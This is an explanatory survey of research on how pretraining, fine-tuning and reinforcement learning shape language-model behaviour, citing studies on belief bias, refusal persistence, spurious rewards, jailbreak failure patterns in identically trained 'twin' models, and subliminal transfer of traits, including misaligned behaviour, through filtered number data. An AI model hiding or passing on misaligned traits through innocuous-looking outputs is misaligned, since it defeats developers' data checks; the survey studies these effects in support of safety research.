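Even with a reliable family tree, comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version shows what changed but cannot settle where a behaviour comes from, because the change depends on both the base model and the fine-tuning data. For example, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, on a scale from −1 to 1. On valid arguments, the open model OLMo-7B scored 0.04 before instruction fine-tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while Google's T5-11B went from −0.03 to 0.50.

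When the researchers fine-tuned each base model on the other's instruction data, most models built on OLMo still scored below zero and most models built on T5 still scored above it. The base models must have differed in some way that affected the scores only after fine-tuning, since both scored close to zero beforehand. The researchers would have attributed the two biases to the instruction data if they had only compared scores before and after fine-tuning.

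Comparing the two finished models doesn't help either, because they differ in both base and data. Researchers need models that differ in only one of these.

### Cross-tuning

Cross-tuning means fine-tuning each of two base models on each of two datasets. Itzhak and colleagues used OLMo and T5 as the base models, and Tulu-2 (conversations with an assistant) and Flan (more than 1,000 language tasks) as the datasets. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which gave 12 models. If biases come mainly from the instruction data, models that share a dataset should have similar biases whatever their base. If they come mainly from pretraining, the models with similar biases should be those that share a base.

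The researchers tested 32 cognitive biases. Most tests compare a neutral prompt with one containing an irrelevant detail that tends to sway people. To test for anchoring, for example, the neutral prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other prompt first asks whether that share will be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives the bias score. Each model has 32 scores, and the researchers measured the distance between the models' sets of scores.

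They then checked whether the models grouped better by base or by dataset, using the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its own group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score of a grouping measures how much closer models are, on average, to their own group than to the other. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means models are hardly closer to their own group than to the other.

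| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but the silhouette score for grouping by base was only 0.104, which indicates weak separation. Models with different bases were only about 12% farther apart than models with the same base. The researchers shuffled the group labels 100 times to test whether chance could explain the scores, and only the grouping by base did significantly better than the shuffled groupings. A more detailed analysis, with separate scores for 200 scenarios per bias, found that instruction data also had some effect of its own. Both groupings beat chance in that analysis, with silhouette scores of 0.066 for the base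 and 0.034 for the data.

Part of the weakness may come from noise. Itzhak and colleagues also compared their models with the versions that the original developers had fine-tuned on the same data. Even when averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The main comparison also used only two base models, which differ in much more than their pretraining text. T5 has separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer, while OLMo does both with a single network. Any of these differences could produce the grouping by base, and even two pretraining runs on the same data can give different models. A second comparison partly addresses this problem by using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are much more alike in architecture. Versions that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of shared chatbot conversations, also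 grouped by base. This comparison is less controlled, however, because those developers did not all use the same training settings.

It also addresses a concern about the fine-tuning method. To save computing power, the researchers trained their own models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This might have limited how far fine-tuning could move a model from its base. The Llama and Mistral versions showed the same pattern, even though ordinary fine-tuning had updated all their weights.

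The result still depends on which datasets the experiment used, and neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was designed to change cognitive biases. A dataset full of answers that show anchoring bias might easily outweigh the base model's influence, so the study does not establish that pretraining generally matters more than post-training for biases.

### Forking a model before post-training

Forking avoids most of these confounds because the branches share an architecture, their starting weights and nearly all of their pretraining. Lu and colleagues used this design and found that preference training lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the branch whose pretraining ended with web text, but by only 24.0 points in the branch whose pretraining ended with safety text.

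After supervised fine-tuning, the safety branch refused no more often than the web branch, so it had no initial advantage in refusals. The two branches also scored within about a point of each other on capability and instruction following.

The safety text described harmful scenarios and gave unsafe draft answers with critiques and revisions. Copying refusal phrases probably does not explain its effect, because another branch ended with text about values and AI conduct that contained more explicit refusals, and that branch had no consistent protection. The safety branch also did not keep more of its refusals simply by learning less from later training. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues trained both branches by reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors. The branches reached almost the same accuracy, 59.4% and 58.7%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only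 6.1 in the safety branch.

To test whether order mattered, the researchers trained two more branches on the same safety text and the same ordinary web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each branch lost during preference training, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test set | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
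| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Both branches had seen the same text, so exposure to it cannot explain the difference.

The effect nearly disappears when the final text is a small enough share of pretraining. When the model was forked after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal (8.2 once the researchers removed test prompts that overlapped with the text). At 504 billion tokens, the same amount preserved 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds, and at 4 trillion it preserved about 0.5. At the 49-billion fork, 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none. Commercial developers pretrain on trillions of tokens, so a comparable final stretch would have to be tens of billions of tokens long.

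The protection also had drawbacks. The safety branch refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on four capability tests. Automated ratings of how harmful the answers were differed only weakly, if at all, between the branches. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than an ability to recognise harm.

Two models can therefore behave alike now but, because of their training histories, behave differently after the next round of training. The branches behaved alike on the tests used, though the small gap in capability was already present after supervised fine-tuning. A wider set of tests might have told them apart, but it would not necessarily have predicted which one would keep its refusals.

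The same holds for abilities. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After identical reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has made language models much better at mathematics and coding. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. A reward can amplify a habit that it did not create, as may have happened with ChatGPT's creature words. It could likewise amplify a way of solving equations that the model already had.

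Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80% chance on half of the problems and none on the rest.

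| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion weights. On one mathematics test, the largest base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

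With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems that the base model had answered correctly on a test of school mathematics, it had given at least one valid solution to 24. The researchers also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and it was similar to the probability of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. That check covered only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the counts of solved problems.

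In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the base model Qwen3-4B write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained version's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. The base model could evidently write most of each solution once a few tokens were supplied. It could not easily find those tokens alone, since sampling that favours the base model's own most probable solutions brought no improvement.

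The base model should limit what reinforcement learning achieves, because a reward can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one. In their training runs, Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems per step. At that rate, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of success on each answer would produce a correct one about once in 1,000 steps. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues likewise found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) that success depends on whether the base model already makes the desired behaviour likely enough. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, improving much on the base model can take an exponentially large number of rewards in the worst case.

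The argument from many attempts has a weakness, which Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Given enough attempts, a program that types at random would solve every problem, so solving a problem once in k attempts counts as an ability only if k is realistic. They consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic. But if a model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the user can't identify the correct answer without some way to check it. Without such a check, an increase in the success rate from 0.1% to 50% is in practice a new ability. Whether the base model could already solve the problem still matters for a historical explanation, because it determines whether to look for the solution's origin in the pretraining text or in the rewards.

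### Why random rewards can work

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model already has, it might improve the model even when the rewards are wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, started at 49.4% and rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards for particular wrong answers by 24.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

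The researchers attribute the difference to a habit the Qwen model probably learned in pretraining. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the improvement. The Llama models either never wrote code on these problems or did no better when they did, so they had no useful coding habit to amplify.

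Experiments support this account. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, the Qwen model's accuracy rose by 15.0 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. When they withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding the Qwen model for putting its answer in the required format no longer helped. But rewarding wrong answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500, so the habit of writing code is only part of the explanation.

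It is less clear how a coin toss can strengthen any habit. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Random rewards should therefore push a habit up as often as down. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that stops encouraging a token once its probability exceeds

(1 + ε) × its previous probability

With ε at 0.2, a token with 80% probability can rise by 16 percentage points before clipping takes effect, but a token with 1% probability can rise by only 0.2 points. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to write. When the researchers disabled it, code did not become more common over 650 steps, and other runs without clipping improved or got worse by chance.

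In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the improvement, and they found similar gains in some Llama models. They think the model's strength matters more, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by accident.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that the Qwen models had been trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so on a test published after its release. When the researchers trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards reliably improved its performance but random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports similar signs of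 memorised test problems in the newer Qwen3-8B, which also improved when trained with wrong rewards.

Memorised test problems cannot be the whole explanation either, because Mao and colleagues saw improvements from random rewards on problems they had generated themselves. They applied the same training to checkpoints from across the development of OLMo 2 7B. The model was pretrained mostly on web text, then trained on a selected mixture with more task-like material in a shorter stage called mid-training. The table gives the average change in accuracy over several seeds.

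| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Change with correct rewards | Change with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | Near zero | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion) | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | Not compared here | +26.8 |

The last figure came from four out of eight runs reaching 59% to 77.5%. It was also the highest average change among twelve mid-training checkpoints. The lowest was −11.8 points, and only three of the twelve exceeded 10 points. Whether random rewards produce a large gain therefore depends partly on chance, but only some checkpoints can gain this way.

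In the same study, Mao and colleagues tested whether weaker models do worse because random rewards reinforce more of their wrong answers. They trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the mid-training checkpoint had written the answers, it improved by 13.7 points on average, while the pretraining checkpoint improved by 2.9. Both were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

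*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Most of the explanations still involve something the model learned before reinforcement learning, whether a habit, a memorised test or general competence. This makes random rewards a useful control, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends them. Correct rewards gave the Qwen model only 7.7 points more than random ones. Without the control, a researcher would have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to the information in the rewards.

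### Cases where post-training created something new

Some behaviours plainly come from post-training, and a fork is hardly necessary to trace them there. After Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bird names, it wrote in a 19th-century manner when a question mentioned Michael. Pretraining may well have taught the model that style, but its habit of using it in response to Michael came from the bird names.

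New problem-solving abilities are harder to establish. The clearest case in the study by Yue and colleagues involved distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base, however many attempts each was allowed. Because the new material came from another model, the result is weak evidence about what training with rewards can do.

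For reinforcement learning, the best evidence comes from tasks that take many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained to search through documents for answers. It did better with two attempts per question than its base model did with sixteen. That is a large improvement, but a base model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would still fail all sixteen attempts on 72% of such questions, so sixteen are too few to show that it could not answer a question. The same caution applies to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), in which reinforcement learning on early checkpoints raised success on single attempts and within 32 attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites work in which much longer training, or training on tasks with several rounds of action, took models beyond the limits of their base models. Yue and colleagues had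 suggested both as ways reinforcement learning might do more.

Another possibility is that rewards teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69.4% of three-part problems, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on ordinary problems. None of the training problems had three parts, so the model had learned something more general about chaining solutions.

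However, the results are inconsistent. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended chains to between three and five parts only if the model had first seen two-part examples in supervised fine-tuning. Without those examples, the model did not improve, although it could do each part separately. This conflicts with an earlier study in which rewards alone taught a model to combine its skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that rewards improved single mathematical skills but rarely their combination, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

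*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or amplifies existing ones depends on whether the starting model can perform each step and whether it ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts. In experiments with three small models, some checkpoints that performed every step reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After training on a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, they began to produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

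On this view, a model can gain an ability its base model lacked even though every reward went to something it could already do at the time. Success on two-part problems makes three-part solutions likely enough to appear, and rewarding those can make longer ones possible. The base model sets where this process can start, and the choice of training problems affects how far it gets. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning problems to test the value of a better starting point. With the same total computing power, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest unfamiliar problems than reinforcement learning alone.

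## Comparing relatives to measure what ancestry explains

Cross-tuning can show that a base model affects behaviour after post-training, but not whether the effect comes from the base model's pretraining data or from random variation in the training run that produced it. Behavioural geneticists have a similar problem because family members share both genes and surroundings, and one of their solutions, the twin study, also works for models.

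### The twin design

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins are much more alike in a trait than fraternal twins are, genes probably account for the difference. In the simplest version of the method, the share of variation due to genes is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins, so correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 would give 0.8. This assumes that people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones, which critics dispute.

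Researchers who train models can give each one the same treatment. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, applies the design to DataDecide's 75 base models with a billion weights each, three for each of its 25 recipes. The researchers put each base model through the same safety training twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

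Every model answered each of 3,212 adversarial test prompts 20 times, and a program classified each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 answers that were not refusals. The researchers then correlated the 3,212 failure rates between every pair of models.

| What the two models share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and recipe ("twins") | 0.984 |
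| Recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

These figures include a correction for sampling noise. With only 20 answers, a prompt with a true failure rate of 30% can easily score 20% or 40%, so even two copies of the same model would correlate at less than 1. The correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the measured correlation r by the reliability of the two lists:

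corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

A list's reliability, ρ, is how well it would correlate with a second list from the same model. To estimate it, the researchers correlated the failure rates from each model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers, then adjusted the result upwards because each half contained only ten answers. For one recipe, the measured correlation between twins was 0.930 and the reliabilities were about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

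### Which prompts a model fails on

Sharing a pretraining run adds 0.173 (0.984 − 0.811) to the correlation, while sharing a recipe adds only 0.032 (0.811 − 0.779). By this measure, the run matters 5.4 times as much as the recipe for which prompts a model fails on. The gain from sharing a run was between 0.145 and 0.209 in all 25 recipes. It was slightly larger in models with 150 and 300 million weights, and about the same when the researchers replaced the safety data.

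The difference matters for anyone who tests a single model. When a model failed on a prompt at least nine times in ten, its twin did too in 75.0% of cases, compared with 60.9% for a model from another run of the same recipe and 58.7% for a model from another recipe. The researchers could also use a model's list of failure rates to pick out its twin among the 75 runs every time. When they used the lists to identify the recipe of a run that the matching program had not seen, they were right for 24 of 50 models.

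Even models that share neither a run nor a recipe correlate at 0.779, partly because some prompts are harder for every model to refuse. On a subset of prompts, the researchers subtracted the part of each failure rate predictable from general features of the prompt. The advantage of twins over models sharing only a recipe then rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

The judging program could have exaggerated this advantage. It counted many refusals as failures, and since twins often write nearly identical answers, it would tend to make the same mistakes on both. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Without the noise correction, their labels gave an advantage of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the program on the same answers. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but the program's mistakes do not explain the whole effect.

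The recipe's effect may not be small for all data. The 25 recipes draw on only five groups of source datasets, each mostly web text, and every model received the same safety training. A corpus in another language, or one with no text about dangerous subjects, might change a model's weaknesses much more.

### How often a model fails

The recipe matters much more for a model's average failure rate. It accounts for 49% of the variance between models, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. This does not contradict the earlier result, because a correlation ignores the overall level. Consider three models and three prompts:

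| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

The failure rates of A and B across prompts have a correlation of 1, although B fails far more often. A and C fail equally often but have opposite weaknesses. A training recipe can raise or lower the failure rate on most prompts, as between A and B, while chance differences between training runs change which prompts a model fails on most.

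The variance figures are less certain than the correlations. Their 95% intervals run from 12% to 70% for the recipe, 16% to 59% for the base model and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed, so the recipe may not matter more than the run. The recipe explains an estimated 49% of the variation, but that variation is fairly small. Corrected for the program's mistakes, the recipes' average failure rates ranged only from 24.6% to 34.7%. Someone who tested one model from each of two recipes would rank the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the average of all six models per recipe.

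There is therefore no single answer to how much ancestry explains, even for one behaviour in one set of models. A study has to specify whether it measures the amount of a behaviour or its pattern across situations, and which ancestors it compares.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

If a run's data and seed together explained a model's behaviour, repeating the run would reproduce that behaviour. The researchers tested this by repeating one run twice on their own processors, with the same starting weights and data order as the original. They then gave the new base models the same safety training.

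Models from these three runs correlated with one another at 0.844 on average. For that recipe, models from runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814 and twins at 0.985, so repeating the seed closed about 18% of that gap. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed were less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). The researchers also trained two models that shared either the starting weights or the data order with the original run, and sharing either one made no detectable difference.

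The repeated runs began to differ at the first training step. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. The researchers suspect that one such calculation in the attention layers caused the differences, but they did not isolate it. In a test with three runs from the same seed, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. Small differences can grow with every update. At the end of training, the repeated runs' weights were about 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed.

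For this behaviour, then, a run's data and seed do not explain the result. Software that forces the processors to add numbers in a fixed order could make a run repeatable on the same hardware, but a different rounding error could still have led to a different result.

A recipe can still explain what its runs have in common. The repeated runs predicted unseen text about as well as the original, and the recipe had a considerable effect on the average failure rate. To explain a weakness that only one run has, researchers need that run's checkpoints and weights, because the usual record of data and settings would be the same for a run without the weakness. The evidence comes from two repetitions of one run, so other behaviours and larger models may be more reproducible.

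### Why related models are not independent evidence

If ten fine-tuned versions of one base model all flatter their users, the base model may have had the tendency and passed it to all of them, so they don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence that fine-tuning produces flattery. Statisticians can express how much evidence such a group provides as an effective sample size.

If measurements on k models each have variance σ² and every pair correlates at ρ, the variance of their average is

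σ² [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

For n independent models it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would provide an equally precise average:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For ten related models with a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.8, the effective sample size n is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Using a hundred models would hardly help, because n can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.25. Five descendants of each of two unrelated base models would give an n of about 2.4, so including a second family raises n far more than adding another 90 relatives.

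The biologist Joseph Felsenstein addressed the same problem in 1985. Suppose 20 closely related species are all large and long-lived, while 20 species from another group are all small and short-lived. A graph of all 40 would appear to show a strong link between size and lifespan, but each trait may have changed only once, when the ancestors of the two groups separated, leaving a single independent comparison. Felsenstein proposed comparing the differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree, since each difference reflects only what happened after those branches split.

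Correcting for ancestry can overturn a conclusion. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes an apparent correlation between the number of distinct sounds in a language and its number of speakers. At the level of individual languages, the correlation disappears once the analysis includes the languages' family tree.

A researcher studying models can do something similar by comparing each fine-tuned model with its own parent and treating each base model as one case. This removes inherited traits from the comparison. Using one model from each family is simpler, but it does not guarantee independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote did not clearly beat the best single model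 on any of the three datasets.

Kinship increases the overlap in judges' errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judges together provided about 2.6 effective votes. Most of the overlap would have remained if every judge had come from a different family.

### Predicting scores from lineage

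Similarity between related models makes general claims harder to test, but it helps predict how a new model will perform. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) used lineage to predict the benchmark scores of models on Hugging Face. The data covered 2,934 models and about 21,000 questions.

Their method gives each model u a short list of numbers, mᵤ, and each question another list. It predicts whether the model will answer correctly from how well the two lists match. A penalty keeps the lists of related models close together:

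½ Σ Aᵤᵥ ‖mᵤ − mᵥ‖²

Here Aᵤᵥ is 1 if one model was made directly from the other and 0 otherwise. A new model with no test results therefore gets a list close to those of its parents. Tamura and colleagues also tried averaging the results of close relatives. They compared both approaches with a standard method that takes into account a model's architecture, its size and whether it is fine-tuned or merged, but not its parents. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual overall scores.

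| Method | 18 descendants of Qwen 2.5-7B | 200 models from many families |
|---|---|---|
| No lineage | 0.460 | 0.256 |
| Average of close relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Lineage penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |

The method with the lineage penalty gave the best predictions in both tests, but lineage may not explain all of the improvement. The method also uses similarities between questions, which the comparison method does not, and no experiment removed only the lineage penalty. Changing the strength of the penalty by a factor of a million made almost no difference to accuracy. The test on the Qwen family also included only 18 models, so the correlation of 0.719 has a wide 95% interval, from about 0.38 to 0.89.

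Averaging the relatives' results is a clearer test of lineage because it uses no other information. The average predicted scores twice as well as the comparison method across many families, but less well within the Qwen family. This suggests that ancestry is more useful for predicting which family a model resembles than how it differs from its siblings. Within the Qwen family, the average predicted scores on a complex reasoning test fairly well (0.612) but scores on following instructions poorly (0.175). Fine-tuning often aims to improve how models follow instructions, so a parent's score on this skill doesn't predict its child's well.

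### Inheritance and convergence

Models can also resemble each other without a common ancestor. Bats and birds both have wings, although their last common ancestor had none. Biologists call this convergence. Models from separate laboratories may converge because they learn from similar text or because their developers reward similar answers.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined over 1,400 pretraining checkpoints from models spanning three architectures, two training corpora and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion weights. All the models went through similar phases, in which their predictions came to match the frequencies of longer and longer sequences of words.

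Finished models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with the 12.7% expected from guessing. Sharing an architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement, and coming from the same company with 6.6. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they differed in both architecture and company.

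Most of this agreement therefore does not depend on any recorded relationship between models, but the records are incomplete. On another leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Similarity in open-ended writing is harder to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models and reported that different families often gave strikingly similar answers to questions with many good answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the original study's baseline was too easy to beat, because it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed the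 study's similarity threshold even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study still passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect may be real. They also wanted a comparison with people, which *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes. It reports that answers from different model families were more alike than human answers in almost every language tested.

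Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem of measuring similarity by asking for a single word. He gave 105 models from more than 20 laboratories 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt, whereas 31% of people in an earlier American study named it first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories he could compare.

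Common answers like this are weak evidence of ancestry. If 95% of models answer "oak", both models in about 90% of unrelated pairs will do so. If only 1% of models give a certain answer, both models will give it in about one in 10,000 unrelated pairs. A shared rare answer is therefore much better evidence of a connection.

Parikh found that related models share rare answers. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family. About 43 would be expected if models differed only in how often they gave unusual answers and how unusual those answers were. The effect appears only when many pairs are pooled, and no single pair stood out from chance. A common base also does not guarantee similar behaviour, since two DeepSeek models from the same base had different favourite answers in 40 of the 96 categories.

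The convergence seems to begin before post-training. Parikh compared how likely four base models were to give each of the field's most popular answers. The most popular answer was also the most likely one in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 for metaphors, with an opening phrase that imitated an assistant. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, the most common comparison was a river in Llama and a thief in the other two.

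Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich, but the model still preferred to compare time to a river. It adopted the sandwich comparison only when the data included five to seven copies of that example, so fine-tuning can introduce a new preference but more easily strengthens one the base model already has. A fine-tuned model can thus inherit a preference that its base model acquired through convergence, in which case convergence and inheritance explain the same preference at different stages of training.

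Separating the effects of shared weights from those of convergence requires models that had similar training but do not share weights. Given the same post-training, descendants of one base model should be more alike than models from separate runs of the same recipe if the resemblance comes from shared weights, but the two groups should be about equally alike if it comes from convergence. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* makes this comparison and finds evidence of both. Sharing a run made models more alike, but even models from different recipes were fairly similar. That similarity cannot all be convergence in pretraining, because every model also received the same safety training.

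Commercial models have no public repeat runs, so the best substitute is to compare the rare answers that models share. But a company's models usually share data and post-training methods as well as weights, and any of these could explain the similarity. Models from different companies may also be partly related, because two base models with no weights in common may both have learned from the same older chatbot's answers on the web.

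## Traits that pass through generated training data

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs and can inherit its behaviour without receiving any of its weights. Developers often use distillation to give a small model some of a large one's abilities. A visible habit, such as ChatGPT's use of creature words, may spread the same way, and developers can find it by searching the data for those words. But students can also acquire traits from data that never mention those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning.

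### The original experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) to tell a language model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these continuations, without the system prompt, and the copy developed a preference for owls too.

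In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with several animals. They told their cat-loving teacher to think about cats all the time, and gave it requests such as continuing 378, 232, 489, 550 with more three-digit numbers. A filter discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter in the original experiment removed 23% to 38% of the answers, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

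Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour instead of a favourite animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for only a few animals transferred. Traits mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

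### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data could have this effect. In its simplest form, teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Let f be the list of a model's outputs on the prompts used for distillation, such as the number prompts. Let J be the derivative of those outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs are then approximately

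f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + JΔ

The student learns to match them, with half the squared difference as its loss. At θ₀ the slope of this loss is −JᵀJΔ, so one gradient step of size η moves the student's weights by

ηJᵀJΔ

Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

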